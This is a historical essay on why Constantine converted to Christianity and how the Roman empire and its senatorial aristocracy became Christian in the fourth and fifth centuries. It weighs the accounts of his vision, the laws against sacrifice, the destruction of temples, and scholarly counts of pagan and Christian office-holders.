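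## Why did Constantine convert, and did it decide the outcome?

When Constantius died at York in 306, the army there proclaimed his son Constantine emperor. Constantine ruled Britain and Gaul for six years, then invaded Italy in 312. On 28 October he defeated Maxentius, the ruler of Rome, at the Milvian Bridge outside the city. Within months he was giving money and privileges to the churches, and he continued until he died in 337, giving Christianity a patron that none of its rivals ever matched.

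### The accounts of his vision

Five accounts, written over about thirty years, credit Constantine with help from heaven, and they disagree about what he saw.

| Date | Who tells it | What happened | Which god |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | A speaker at Trier | He saw Apollo and Victory offering him laurel wreaths | Apollo |
| 313 | Another speaker at Trier | A "divine mind" revealed itself to him alone | Unnamed |
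| about 314–315 | Lactantius | A dream told him to mark his soldiers' shields | The Christian God |
| 321 | A speaker, probably at Rome | Heavenly armies came to help him, led by his dead father | Unnamed |
| about 337–339 | Eusebius | He saw a cross of light, and then Christ in a dream | The Christian God |

The speaker of 310 describes how Constantine, returning to the Rhine from a campaign, turned off the road to visit "the most beautiful temple in the whole world". There he saw "your Apollo", whose wreaths each promised him thirty years. *Latin Panegyric*, a commentary on the speech of 313, places the temple at Grand in eastern Gaul and cites a political reading of the story. Constantine had just put down a revolt by Maximian, the former emperor who had promoted him, and needed a new claim to power. The speaker of 310 announced that Constantine was descended from an earlier emperor, Claudius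 II. The speaker also wanted favours for his home town, which had its own shrine of Apollo. In a blog post, *In this sign shall you conquer… No, not in that sign*, Pearse doubts that the passage describes a vision and suggests that Constantine only saw statues of gods on which the priests had hung wreaths.

Within three years of the battle at the Milvian Bridge, Lactantius wrote in *Of the Manner in Which the Persecutors Died* that a dream had directed Constantine to put "the heavenly sign" on his soldiers' shields, and that he obeyed and won. The sign was probably a cross with its top bent into a loop, which Christian scribes used to abbreviate the Greek word for cross. It's uncertain how Lactantius knew about the dream. Jerome, a later Christian writer, says Lactantius tutored Constantine's son in Gaul, but *A Man of Visions* (Bhola, 2015) argues that Lactantius never lived there.

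The most famous account of Constantine's conversion, which is also the latest, is in Eusebius's *Life of Constantine*, extracted as *The Conversion of Constantine*. Eusebius says that Constantine wanted divine help against Maxentius's magic. He reflected that earlier emperors who trusted in many gods had died badly, while his father, who honoured one supreme God, had prospered. In his account, Constantine and his whole army saw a cross of light above the sun as he prayed, with the words "Conquer by this". That night Christ told him to copy the sign, and goldsmiths made it into a jewelled standard. Eusebius says the emperor told him this "long afterwards" and swore it was true.

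Bremmer (2006), in *The Vision of Constantine*, thinks Constantine reworked the story of his vision late in life, probably around 335. Eusebius's church history, published in 313 or 314, mentioned divine help but no cross in the sky, and it would be odd if such a learned bishop had missed a miracle that an entire army witnessed. The jewelled standard first appears on coins in 327, and it carried portraits of the emperor's sons, though he had only one son in 312. Bremmer also notes that Constantine's story includes both a vision and a dream, while ancient conversion stories used one or the other.

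Bremmer prefers Lactantius's story of a dream, partly because Lactantius gives Constantine's ally Licinius a dream too. In it, an angel taught Licinius a prayer for his army the night before he fought Maximinus in 313. Bremmer argues that this dream was a response to Constantine's story, and that nobody would have answered a spectacular vision with a mere dream, so Constantine's story must still have been modest. Bhola thinks Lactantius instead invented Constantine's dream on the model of Licinius's. The two dreams are too alike for either to be good evidence of what happened. But Lactantius's story shows that within three years of Constantine's battle, a well-informed Christian believed that he had fought it under a Christian sign.

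### A halo around the sun

In 1993 the German historian Peter Weiss proposed that the stories of Apollo and the cross go back to one real event. Ice crystals high in the atmosphere can bend sunlight into bright rings around the sun, sometimes crossed by bars of light. Weiss argued that Constantine and his army saw such a halo in 310. Constantine first took it for Apollo, whom people identified with the Sun god, and took the rings for wreaths. Later, Christian advisers told him that he had seen the cross. *Visions of Constantine* (Flower 2012) reports that Weiss explained the words in the sky as Constantine's interpretation of the sign, not something he had read there, and adds that no astronomer has recorded a halo with words in it.

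Weiss's halo theory explains why Eusebius says a whole army witnessed the vision, why the cross stood above the sun, and why Constantine placed the event on a march before the Italian war. The historian Timothy Barnes had thought that the speaker of 310 invented his story, but changed his mind after reading Weiss. Bremmer thinks the anachronisms in Eusebius refute the theory, but they refute only his date for the military standard. Constantine could have seen a real halo and embellished the story twenty-five years later.

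The speech of 310 is a bigger difficulty. It puts the vision at a temple and mentions no soldiers, and a flatterer is unlikely to have left out thousands of witnesses. Bhola argues that the speaker avoided mentioning the halo because it was an omen of civil war. That is possible but hard to test, because the theory would fit the speech whether or not it mentioned a halo. The theory also doesn't explain the most important step, which is how Constantine came to see the vision as Christian. If he saw a halo and took it for Apollo, the sight did not make him a Christian until somebody persuaded him to reinterpret it.

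### Calculation or belief?

In 1853 the Swiss historian Jacob Burckhardt argued that a political genius like Constantine must have been "essentially unreligious". He saw Constantine's sermons as instruments of power, much as newspapers were for the governments of Burckhardt's own day. The case for calculation also rests on the political circumstances. Bishops led organised groups in hundreds of cities, and Galerius had admitted in 311 that persecution had failed. Constantine's later rivals also ruled the east, where most Christians lived.

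Norman Baynes replied in a 1929 lecture that Constantine's own letters and laws show that he believed the Christian God had given him a mission. Barnes agreed and argued that Constantine was a convinced Christian from 312. Paul Veyne, a French historian of Rome, argued in a 2007 book that Constantine was a sincere believer who gained little politically from converting.

The small number of Christians in the West supports Veyne's view. Constantine lived at Trier, in one of the regions that Harnack thought had hardly any Christians. They were also few in the western army and fewer in the senate. Maxentius had already stopped persecuting them, so Constantine could not present himself as their rescuer in Italy. An emperor who wanted their goodwill could have won it simply by leaving them alone. Political calculation explains fairly well why Constantine tolerated Christians, but not why he gave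 them so much more.

At first sight, the coins support Burckhardt. *Constantine's Devotion to the Sun after 324* (Wallraff 2001) contrasts one silver coin of 315, which has a small monogram of Christ on the emperor's helmet, with the many coins that show the Sun god as his companion. The Sun god coins continued until about 325. In Constantinople, his new capital, a statue of him wearing the Sun's crown of rays stood on a column. In a fresco in the imperial palace at the Lateran in Rome, the Sun god's horses are more than three feet high, while the Christian sign on the same wall measures about four inches.

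Wallraff thinks Constantine was trying to bring the whole empire's religion together, with the emphasis on the Sun before 324. A cynic could have done this, but so could a sincere Christian whose soldiers and taxpayers were mostly pagan. Christians called Christ the true sun, so the image did not force anyone to choose between Christ and the Sun. The size and number of the images are also poor measures of Constantine's belief, since mint officials reused familiar designs and the palace painter may have had his own ideas.

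Constantine's letters are better evidence. In 314 he wrote to Aelafius, a Christian official, about the quarrel between Caecilian and his opponents in Africa. He said that if he ignored such disputes, God might become angry with the human race and with him personally. He told the bishops at Arles that he himself was awaiting the judgement of Christ. The letters can't prove that he meant this, because he was writing to Christians who would have liked to hear it. But if he was only using the bishops, he had no need to confess his fears to an administrator.

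Constantine was baptized only in 337, when he was dying, but this proves very little about whether his faith was sincere. Christians believed that baptism washed away all earlier sins and could not be repeated, so many put it off. An emperor had particular reason to wait, because he would go on ordering executions. Constantine, for example, had his eldest son, Crispus, put to death in 326.

T. G. Elliott has argued that Constantine grew up a Christian and so never converted. Bremmer rejects this because Constantine's father died a pagan, and Constantine served for years as an officer under Diocletian, who required his soldiers to sacrifice.

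The distinction between calculation and belief is partly modern. Romans expected gods to repay worship with victory, and in Eusebius's account Constantine compared gods by how well their worshippers had done. In a letter of 313, Constantine freed the African clergy from public duties because, he wrote, their worship brought great benefits to the state. He could have made this calculation and sincerely believed it. He had sought the Christian God's help in a battle he expected to be difficult, and he had won.

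### Bishops, audiences and petitions

Some historians think asking whether Constantine was sincere distracts from more useful questions. H. A. Drake argued in 2000 that Constantine wanted a broad consensus around one supreme God, which both moderate Christians and many pagans could accept. The inscription on the arch the senate dedicated to him in Rome in 315 fits this view well, since it attributes his victory to the prompting of "the divinity" without naming a god. Drake's view explains less well why the new money went to churches rather than temples of the Sun.

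Raymond Van Dam dates the change in Constantine's religious language to his dealings with the bishops at Arles in 314. Bremmer reaches a similar conclusion from modern research on conversion, which finds, as Lofland and Stark did, that converts usually take up a group's doctrine after joining it. By 313 Constantine had a Spanish bishop, Ossius of Corduba, among his advisers. Unlike most converts, an emperor can choose his friends, so we still need to explain why Constantine preferred the company of bishops.

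The date of Constantine's speech to "the assembly of the saints", a long sermon, could show how quickly he learned to speak as a Christian. Flower reports that the historian Klaus Girardet dates it early because he thinks an unnamed villain in it is Maximinus, who lost to Licinius in 313. Barnes thinks the villain is Licinius and dates the speech to 325. If Girardet is right, Constantine was preaching like an experienced Christian very soon after his victory, but Flower thinks Girardet doesn't argue sufficiently that the villain is Maximinus.

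Noel Lenski focuses on Constantine's audiences rather than on the emperor himself. He reads the inscription on Constantine's arch as distinctly pagan, which would mean that the senators described his victory in their own terms. His 2016 book on Constantine and the cities shows how local communities used the emperor's religion to get what they wanted. The small Phrygian town of Orcistus asked to become a city again and mentioned, along with its good roads and water supply, that its people were all Christians. Constantine granted the request and singled out their religion as a crowning argument. His subjects had learned that mentioning Christianity could help a petition, whatever he himself believed.

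### What he changed

Early in 313 Constantine and Licinius met at Milan and agreed that everyone could worship as they chose. Galerius had already allowed Christians to meet, but the new agreement also required that churches get back their confiscated property at once and without payment. People who had bought the property could ask the state for compensation. Joining the church became safe, though this also removed the fear that had kept out half-hearted people. Giving became safe too, because donors no longer had to fear that the next emperor would seize their gifts.

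Freeing the clergy from civic burdens affected a narrower group. Town councillors paid for public services out of their own pockets and made up the difference when taxes fell short. Ordination could therefore save a councillor's family estate, though the exemption was worth nothing to a slave. So many men took advantage of it that in 320 Constantine banned councillors and their descendants from becoming clergy. He repeated the ban in 326, ruling that the rich should meet secular obligations and the churches should support the poor. The ban is the best evidence that material incentives drew people into the church, because Constantine had no reason to invent a problem caused by his own generosity.

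He also gave the bishop of Rome property at the Lateran and built a church there about 100 metres long. By one modern estimate it held 3,000 people, about forty times as many as the hall at Dura-Europos. It had room for curious people, who could attend for years without committing themselves, and passers-by could see from it that the emperor favoured the church. Congregations had needed committed members because they relied on members' gifts. Land and income from Constantine now covered some of the expenses, so the church could take in many half-hearted people too.

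According to Eusebius, Constantine appointed mostly Christian governors after he took the east from Licinius in 324, and forbade the pagan ones to sacrifice. Barnes largely accepts this. Others think Eusebius exaggerated, as he did about Constantine's ban on sacrifice. Even if he did, an ambitious man had a reason to join the church if he suspected that baptism, or at least attendance, would help his career. Eusebius, who admired nearly everything Constantine did, complained that people joined the church under false pretences and deceived the emperor.

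These changes mattered most to people who owned land, held office or lived near a large church. A farmer in Gaul who rented his land, sacrificed for rain and never saw a bishop had about the same reasons to convert in 330 as in 300.

### Was he necessary?

Stark thought Constantine was responding to Christianity's growth, not causing it, since any emperor around 300 could see that it would continue. Veyne thought that without Constantine, Christianity might have remained a minority sect, lively and admired but one of many.

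The growth models seem to support Stark, since the logistic curve makes most of the empire Christian by 400 without any allowance for an emperor. But the calculation simply assumes that growth stayed equally fast after 312. With the same share in 310, about 13 per cent, other assumptions give very different results for 400:

| Growth in the ratio of Christians to others, per decade after 310 | Christian share in 400 |
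|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 27 per cent |
| none | 13 per cent |

If growth would have continued at 40 per cent anyway, Constantine was unnecessary to the outcome. If it would have fallen to 10 per cent as Christians ran out of easy recruits, he, his sons and their successors may have roughly tripled the final Christian share of the population. The models can't be used to tell which case is right because they contain no information about an empire without a Christian ruler.

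Ehrman's estimates, which put the number of Christians in 300 at 3 million, imply that the ratio of Christians to non-Christians grew by about 35 per cent a decade in the third century and 34 per cent in the fourth. On these figures, Constantine's favour produced no visible acceleration. A supporter of Stark can say that it therefore changed nothing, and a supporter of Veyne can say that it prevented a slowdown that was already due. Ehrman's totals are partly guesswork, so they are weak evidence for either view.

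Depauw and Clarysse based their estimates on names in Egyptian documents. If a quarter of Egyptians were Christian in 313 and 70 per cent in 400, the ratio of Christians to non-Christians grew by roughly 25 per cent a decade. That is slower than Stark's rate for the earlier centuries, which would be surprising if imperial support had greatly speeded up conversion. But there is no reliable rate for Egypt before 313 to compare it with, and changes in names lag a generation behind changes in belief.

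Another emperor might have converted if Constantine had not, and the odds should have improved as the number of Christians in the army and the cities grew each decade. But Constantine doesn't seem to have converted because of the number of Christians around him, so a larger number would not guarantee that another emperor would. A determined persecutor could also have come first. Constantine's long life probably mattered as much as his conversion. He and his sons ruled without a break until 361, so a whole generation grew up under Christian emperors. If he had died in 315 with the same beliefs, his successor could have cancelled most of his gifts to the church within a year.

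It is unclear whether Christianity could have won a majority without an emperor's support, but it needed that support to become compulsory, because only an emperor could issue the laws that later banned sacrifice.

### Armenia and Persia

In Armenia, a kingdom between the Roman and Persian empires, King Tiridates converted early in the fourth century. According to the Armenian tradition, he had imprisoned a Christian named Gregory in a pit and executed a group of Christian women. He then fell ill and went mad, and Gregory cured him. Tiridates and Gregory toured the country with troops, pulled down temples and gave their estates to the new church. Armenia stayed Christian even after the Persian king Yazdegerd II tried to impose Zoroastrianism around 450. Armenian nobles revolted, and within a few decades Persia conceded their right to keep their religion.

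Nobody knows how many Armenians were already Christians when their king changed the country's religion, so the conversion gives Veyne only uncertain support, even though it happened in one reign. The main account, attributed to Agathangelos, dates from the fifth century and is full of miracles. If the traditional date of 301 is right, Armenia converted independently of Constantine. Many historians now prefer a date around 314, which would mean that King Tiridates, a Roman ally, may have been following the new ruler of the west. Many villagers also kept their old rites long after the king's baptism, and there was no scripture in Armenian until the language got its own alphabet, about 405.

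No Persian king ever converted, and Christians remained a minority through Shapur II's long persecution and the bouts of violence that followed. Even so, a synod held with the king's permission in 410 organised a national church, which by the sixth century had bishops across the empire and missionaries in Central Asia. Christians were numerous in Mesopotamia, perhaps a majority in some districts. But the nobility and the Zoroastrian priests, backed by the state, kept them from reaching the position that Roman Christians held by 400.

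Persia is a poor guide to how Christianity would have fared in Rome without Constantine, mainly because his conversion also affected Persia's Christians. Once Rome had a Christian emperor, they looked like Roman sympathisers. Constantine commended them to Shapur in a letter, which probably added to the suspicion. Roman pagans also had no single priesthood as organised as the Zoroastrian one to oppose conversion. Arab armies conquered Persia in the mid-seventh century, so nobody can know whether its Christians would eventually have converted a king or become a majority.

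## How did the empire and its aristocracy become Christian after Constantine?

When Constantine died in 337, most people in the empire, including most senators at Rome, still worshipped the old gods. Over the next two centuries emperors banned sacrifice, closed temples and finally ordered the remaining pagans to accept baptism. The number of people these laws converted is hard to estimate, because the same emperors also offered Christians money, privileges and careers.

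### The laws in order

| Date | Issued by | Ban or order | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Constantius II and Constans | No sacrifice | Left vague |
| 356 | Constantius II | No sacrifice or worship of images; temples to close | Death and loss of property |
| 361–363 | Julian | Temples to reopen and sacrifices to resume | None |
| 380 | Theodosius I and his colleagues | Everyone to hold the faith of Rome and Alexandria | God's punishment, then the emperors' |
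| February 391 | Theodosius I and his colleagues | No sacrifice or worship in temples | Fines for officials |
| November 392 | Theodosius I | No pagan rites, even at home | Charge of treason, confiscation or a fine, depending on the rite |
| 529 | Justinian | Pagans to accept baptism | Loss of property; death for returning to sacrifice |

Constantius II and Constans, two of Constantine's sons, issued the first surviving general ban on sacrifice. They demanded an end to "the madness of sacrifices" and cited a law of their father's. That citation is the main evidence for the view that Constantine had already banned all sacrifice. A year later Constans ordered officials to leave the temples outside the walls of Rome standing, because some of the public games had begun there.

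In February 356 Constantius, by then the only emperor, threatened death for anyone who sacrificed or worshipped images. In another law, which scholars date to 346, 354 or 356, he closed the temples "in all places and all cities" and threatened offenders with "the avenging sword", in Fordham University's translation. Provincial governors who failed to punish offenders faced the same penalty. Roux's *Codex Theodosianus XVI.10.12* mentions the historian Roland Delmaire's alternative reading, that Constantius banned sacrifice only inside temples and still allowed it at open-air altars.

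Constantius's cousin Julian succeeded him in November 361 and reversed all this. He reopened the temples, took away the clergy's tax exemptions and recalled the bishops whom Constantius had exiled. According to the historian Ammianus Marcellinus, he hoped the bishops would fight each other. In 362 he barred Christians from teaching classical literature, on the grounds that nobody could honestly teach Homer while despising Homer's gods. Ammianus, a pagan who admired Julian, thought the ban harsh.

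Some people changed religion quickly. Hecebolius, a teacher in Constantinople, was a keen Christian under Constantius and an equally keen pagan under Julian. After Julian's death he lay down at a church door and begged the congregation to trample on him. But when Julian went to Apollo's shrine near Antioch for a yearly festival, he found no crowd and no animals to sacrifice except a goose that the priest had brought from home. Antioch was one of the most Christian cities in the empire, so its response may not have been typical. Julian died fighting the Persians in June 363, after less than twenty months as sole emperor, and every later emperor was a Christian.

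Theodosius aimed the law of 380 first at other Christians. He sent it to the people of Constantinople, where an Arian bishop, Demophilus, controlled the churches. The emperors said the law applied to all their subjects, but its threats made sense only for rival Christians, who would be called heretics and could no longer call their meeting places churches. When Theodosius reached the city that November, he told Demophilus to accept the official doctrine or give up his churches, and Demophilus left to hold services outside the walls. Theodosius did not ban all sacrifice for another ten years. In 381 and 385 he and his co-emperors banned only sacrifices meant to reveal the future.

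In February 391 the emperors forbade sacrifice and worship in temples in a letter to Albinus, the prefect of the city of Rome. A judge who entered a temple to worship owed fifteen pounds of gold, and lesser governors owed six or four. Another letter, in June, extended the ban to Egypt. The law of 392 also covered household religion. People could no longer burn incense to their household gods, pour wine for a guardian spirit, tie ribbons round a tree or build an altar of turf. Examining an animal's entrails became treason, because people used them to predict when an emperor would die.

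Under Theodosius's law, anyone who burned incense to an image lost the house or land where it happened, and some kinds of sacrifice carried a fine of twenty-five pounds of gold. That was 1,800 gold coins, at a time when a poor family could perhaps live on five a year. Theodosius must have had landowners in mind, since no peasant could have paid. Roux adds that the law at first applied only in the east, because a rival emperor, Eugenius, held the west.

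None of these emperors ordered pagans to become Christians. Salzman's *The Making of a Christian Aristocracy* (2002) dates the first such order to 529, when Justinian told the unbaptised to bring their wives, children and households to church for instruction and baptism, or lose their property. In 542 he sent a monk named John to western Asia Minor, and John later claimed to have baptised some 70,000 pagans. He was boasting, but the mission makes sense only if many people in the region were still pagans, five centuries after Paul had preached there.

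### Did officials enforce the laws?

Constantius didn't act on his threats. When he visited Rome in 357, a year after issuing a law that threatened death for sacrifice, he admired the temples and filled vacancies in the pagan priesthoods. In 359 his officials tried people at Scythopolis in Palestine over questions they had put to an Egyptian oracle. According to Ammianus, an elderly philosopher named Demetrius admitted that he had sacrificed since his youth. The court tortured him, but it accepted that he had only wanted to please the god and let him go home to Alexandria, even though the law of 356 required his death.

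Emperors were still ordering temples to close in 399 and banning sacrifice in 435. Salzman concludes from the order of 399 that the temples had stayed in use. But repeated bans are weaker evidence that the laws failed than they seem, because many were letters to a single official, and a second ban might have been for another region or from a new emperor. Jill Harries argued in 1999 that emperors also repeated laws because officials and subjects kept asking about them, which would mean that people were using them. *Notes on the Theodosian legal code 438 AD* (Pearse 2010) quotes an account of how the imperial office answered judges' questions. According to that account, the office left out names and places, so a reply about one case looked like a rule for everyone. If some of the anti-pagan laws began that way, a ban that appears to cover the whole empire may have started with one complaint.

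The choice of officials is better evidence. Salzman lists Albinus, the official to whom the ban of February 391 was addressed, as a pagan. In 408 Honorius, who ruled the west, barred pagans from high office. Generidus, a pagan commander stationed at Rome, stopped performing his duties, and Honorius withdrew the law because he needed him. Pagans were excluded from imperial service for good in 415, according to ACOUP, or in 416, according to Salzman.

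In April 423 Honorius and Theodosius II, the eastern emperor, mentioned surviving pagans, "although we now believe that there are none". Two months later they had to forbid Christians to attack pagans who were living quietly.

### Temples, monks and a synagogue

Much of the violence came from people who had no legal authority to use it. In about 386 Libanius, a pagan teacher at Antioch, complained to Theodosius that black-robed monks were attacking village temples with sticks, stones and iron bars, although no law told them to. They had some protection from Cynegius, the prefect of the east, a devout Christian who closed most of the temples in Egypt. Some villagers fought back. When Marcellus, bishop of Apamea in Syria, took soldiers and gladiators to destroy a temple, local people caught him and burned him alive.

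In 388, a Christian crowd in Callinicum, on the Euphrates, burned down a synagogue with their bishop's support, and monks destroyed a church of the Valentinians, whom most Christians considered heretics. The emperor Theodosius ordered that the bishop pay for a new synagogue and that the monks be punished. Ambrose, bishop of Milan, objected that a Christian emperor must not make a bishop build a house for Jews. He stopped a service that Theodosius was attending and refused to continue until the emperor promised to drop the matter. Judaism was legal, and in 393 Theodosius told his eastern commander to punish Christians who destroyed synagogues, but Ambrose had already shown that a determined bishop could protect rioters from punishment.

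The Serapeum, the great temple of Serapis at Alexandria, was destroyed in 391 or 392. Theophilus, the city's bishop, had paraded sacred objects from another shrine through the streets to mock them. Pagans attacked the Christians, then barricaded themselves in the Serapeum with hostages and killed some of them. Theodosius pardoned the killers but ordered an end to the cult. Many people believed that the earth would collapse if anyone harmed the statue of Serapis, but a soldier took an axe to it and nothing happened. Christian historians add that the Nile flooded generously that year and that some pagans converted. Their account resembles a miracle story, except that force is used to show that a god has no power. Roux takes the law of June 391 as evidence that Theodosius had sent officials to destroy the temple, but the surviving text only bans sacrifice and visits to temples.

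Archaeologists have found few temples that were violently destroyed. Luke Lavan, who surveyed the excavations in 2011, reported violent destruction at about 2.4 per cent of the known temples in Gaul, and in Egypt only at the Serapeum. Most temples decayed after cities and rich families stopped paying for repairs, and builders then took the stone. Others were reused. The Parthenon in Athens probably became a church no earlier than the late fifth century, and the Pantheon in Rome became one in 609.

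These findings show that bishops' biographers exaggerated how much was demolished, but they are less useful for measuring coercion. If a governor locked a temple and took its land, it would decay as slowly as if its worshippers had lost interest. Excavators also can't easily tell who smashed a statue, or when.

### Augustine changes his mind

Augustine gives the best account of how force was supposed to produce belief. In about 408 he explained his views in a letter to Vincentius, the bishop of a small group that had split from the Donatists. Augustine had at first thought that no one should be forced into the Catholic church, because it would fill up with people who were only pretending to believe. His colleagues changed his mind with examples, starting with his home town, Thagaste. It had been entirely Donatist until fear of the imperial laws made it Catholic, and now, he wrote, its people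 hated Donatism as if they had never belonged to it.

Augustine gave several reasons why coercion worked. Some Donatists had wanted to leave for years but were afraid of their own side. Others had never thought about the question and stayed because their parents had been Donatists, or believed lies about what Catholics did at the altar, until fines made them go and look. He also quoted Luke's gospel, where a host tells his servant to "compel people to come in" to a banquet, and used the verse again in 417. He accepted fines and exile but opposed executing Donatists.

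Augustine was reporting the gratitude of people over whom he had power, and anyone who still resented the change had good reason not to tell him. Libanius had warned Theodosius that people converted by force had changed only what they said. Such a convert could go on praying silently to the old gods. Still, Augustine's account is plausible for Donatists, who already shared his creed and most of his worship. Coming to welcome the change would be a much bigger step for a villager who thought that the harvest depended on a sacrifice.

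A convert's sincerity also matters less after a generation. A farmer might attend a Catholic church only to keep his land, but his children would grow up attending it and might never see a sacrifice.

MacMullen argued that coercion played a large part in Christianization. In his 1984 book he described how laws, soldiers and mobs replaced miracles as a means of conversion, and in a 1997 book he argued that paganism remained lively for centuries and that only sustained force ended it. Peter Brown, a historian of late antiquity, and others give more weight to patronage and social pressure, and suspect that stories of smashed idols reflect how Christian writers wanted the victory to look.

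The two explanations, patronage and coercion, overlap in practice. In 401 Augustine thanked Pammachius, a Roman senator, for urging the tenants on his African estates to leave the Donatists. Pammachius used no soldiers, but a tenant thinking of refusing had to consider that Pammachius owned his farm. Coercion will look more common if historians count landlords' requests as threats rather than patronage.

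### Counting Christian office-holders

Emperors had much less power over senators than over villagers. The pagan historian Zosimus says that in about 394 Theodosius asked the senate at Rome to give up the old religion, and no one agreed. But the Christian poet Prudentius says that the senate freely voted for Christianity. Nobody is sure the meeting took place. For better evidence, scholars have counted the men known to have held high office and sorted them by religion.

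Raban von Haehling produced the largest count in 1978, which Turchin used to test his growth curve. It covers both halves of the empire and points to gradual change with a turning point under Gratian, western emperor from 367 to 383. Barnes (1995) reworked the evidence in *Statistics and the Conversion of the Roman Aristocracy* and concluded that the change started before Constantine and happened much faster. According to Salzman, Barnes thought it was largely complete under Constantine and Constantius II.

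Salzman made her own list of 414 western aristocrats, men and women, whose religion is certain or nearly so. The table gives her counts for the men in the highest offices, grouped by when each man's career peaked, with percentages calculated from those counts.

| Period | Pagans | Christians | Christian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 284–324 | 13 | 2 | 13 per cent |
| 337–361, Constantine's sons | 11 | 12 | 52 per cent |
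| 361–367, Julian to Valentinian I | 14 | 1 | 7 per cent |
| 367–383, Gratian | 3 | 17 | 85 per cent |
| 383–392, Valentinian II | 7 | 5 | 42 per cent |
| 392–423 | 17 | 37 | 69 per cent |

In these figures, Christians equalled pagans in number under Constantine's sons, had a clear majority under Gratian, lost it, and gained a lasting majority only after 392. But the aristocracy can't have gone from half Christian to almost wholly pagan and back within about twenty years. The swings must mostly reflect whom the emperors chose, and perhaps the small numbers. The table is therefore a poor guide to what senators as a whole believed.

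It also has no figures for Constantine's sole rule, from 324 to 337, which is crucial to Barnes's case. Salzman states that nobody in her sample reached his highest office then. Yet her appendix lists six men who governed the city of Rome in those years, a post near the top of any senator's career. Three were Christians, compared with one of the five she lists for 312 to 323, which gives Barnes some support. Under Constantine's sons the share fell to three of twelve, but all eight men she lists from 376 to 382 were Christians.

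The counts differ partly because the scholars counted different things. Von Haehling's total of 757 appears to count each office separately, so a man who held three offices counts three times. Barnes complains that a reviewer mistook the total for 757 men. Barnes also found that von Haehling had attributed to Constantine three appointments made after his death. Salzman classes all three appointees as pagans or probable pagans, so the mistake made Constantine's appointments look more pagan than they were.

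The scholars also disagree about what proves a man's religion. Von Haehling counted the prefect Limenius as a possible pagan because a man of that name had prayed to Fortune to kill Libanius. Salzman left him out because she doubted that the two were the same man or that such a prayer meant much. Lost evidence is probably a larger problem. Von Haehling estimated that historians know the names of 56 per cent of the governors of Achaea, in Greece, between 324 and 450, but Barnes puts the figure below 30 per cent. Salzman's 414 people are about 1 per cent of the aristocracy, which she estimates at 36,000 or more over her period. Christians also preserved more records of Christians, so all the counts may exaggerate the number of Christians.

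### The Altar of Victory

The best-documented quarrel between senators and a Christian emperor was over an altar in the senate house. Augustus had set up a statue of the goddess Victory there, and senators burned incense on her altar before their meetings. Constantius II removed the altar in 357, and it was restored soon afterwards, probably under Julian. In 382 Gratian removed it again but left the statue. He also ended public funding for the old cults, confiscated property that people had left to them, and ended their priests' exemption from public duties.

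Quintus Aurelius Symmachus, a leading pagan senator, took a protest to Gratian's court, but Gratian refused to see him. After Gratian's murder in 383, Symmachus tried again as prefect of Rome, writing in 384 to the new emperor, Valentinian II, who was about thirteen. He argued that the old rites had driven Hannibal from the walls and served Rome well for centuries. He imagined the city as an old woman asking to keep the customs she had lived by. Everyone sees the same stars, he wrote, and there cannot be only one road to so great a mystery. He added that senators swore their oaths at the altar, that the treasury had no right to take bequests, and that a famine had followed the cuts.

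Ambrose replied twice, once before reading the petition and once after. He warned Valentinian that if he gave way, he could come to church but would find either no bishop there or one who would resist him. He argued that Christian senators should not have to sit in the smoke of a pagan altar. Rome owed its victories to its soldiers rather than its gods, he said, since Hannibal had worshipped the same gods. He added that the world improves with age and that no one is too old to learn. He challenged those who wanted the temples' wealth restored to count the prisoners the temples had ransomed and the poor they had fed. Christians did not need to guess at the mystery, he wrote, because God had told them the answer.

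Valentinian refused Symmachus's petition. Symmachus had the more generous argument, but he was asking for money as well as tolerance, because he believed that rites for the Roman people counted only if the public paid for them. A handful of rich pagans could have supported the Vestals, the priestesses who tended Rome's sacred fire, but few seem to have tried. Ambrose also claimed that most senators were Christians. Salzman suspects that this was rhetoric, although it would fit what is known of the men appointed to office under Gratian.

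### Eugenius and the battle of the Frigidus

In May 392 Valentinian II died, perhaps by suicide, and his general Arbogast made Eugenius emperor in the west. Eugenius was a Christian, but Nicomachus Flavianus, a pagan senator, became his chief minister in Italy. Eugenius twice refused to restore funds to the temples, then gave the money to pagan senators as a personal gift. In September 394 Theodosius defeated him at the river Frigidus, in what is now Slovenia, and Flavianus killed himself. Christian writers say the losing side had images of Jupiter and Hercules. Many modern historians, following Herbert Bloch in the 1940s, saw the battle as the last stand of an organised pagan revival.

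Alan Cameron, a British classicist, rejected this in *The Last Pagans of Rome* (2011). He argued that the earliest accounts describe an ordinary civil war, and that the Christian historian Rufinus turned it into a religious one about eight years later. An anonymous poem attacking a pagan prefect had seemed to show Flavianus reviving festivals, but Cameron thought its target was Praetextatus, who died in 384. He also argued that senators who edited old Latin books were not resisting Christianity, because Christian senators edited them too. Cameron did not claim that paganism had disappeared. A book he co-wrote in 1993, quoted by Barnes, called the aristocracies of Rome and Athens "substantially pagan into the late fourth century".

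In 2013 a group of mainly Italian scholars replied to Cameron in *The Strange Death of Pagan Rome*, edited by Rita Lizzi Testa. Critics think he underrated how much the old cults still meant to men like Flavianus and portrayed them as too passive. One disputed piece of evidence is an inscription from Ostia that records the restoration of a *cella* of Hercules under Eugenius. Bloch took the *cella* for a temple, but in 2010 the archaeologist Douglas Boin argued that it was a hall in a bath building, which fits Cameron's view better.

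Cameron is more convincing about how the revolt was organised than about what its supporters felt. The revolt began with a general's quarrel at court, under a Christian emperor who put off the pagans' one known request. Flavianus may well have hoped that victory would bring back the sacrifices. But his son, whom Salzman lists as a probable pagan, governed Rome for Eugenius and again in 399 under Theodosius's son Honorius. Honorius's court would probably not have appointed him if it believed it had just won a religious war.

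### Why senators converted

The most obvious motive for aristocrats to convert was the prospect of imperial appointments. ACOUP credits preference in official posts, among other benefits, with bringing the elite into the church. Salzman's figures are consistent with this. Men who made careers in the imperial administration were mostly Christian (18 Christians to 8 pagans), while those who followed the traditional senatorial career were mostly pagan (86 pagans to 49 Christians). The difference may also reflect where the men came from, since about two-thirds of Gallic senators were Christian, about three-fifths of Italian senators were pagan, and more Gauls worked in the administration.

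Salzman herself thinks emperors had less influence than this suggests. They needed men whom people in Italy would obey, and they filled posts on the recommendation of powerful friends, some of them pagans. An emperor who ignored these recommendations lost honour among the people whose support he needed. This explains why pagans kept getting posts, though an ambitious man with no famous ancestors might still have found it easier to advance as a Christian.

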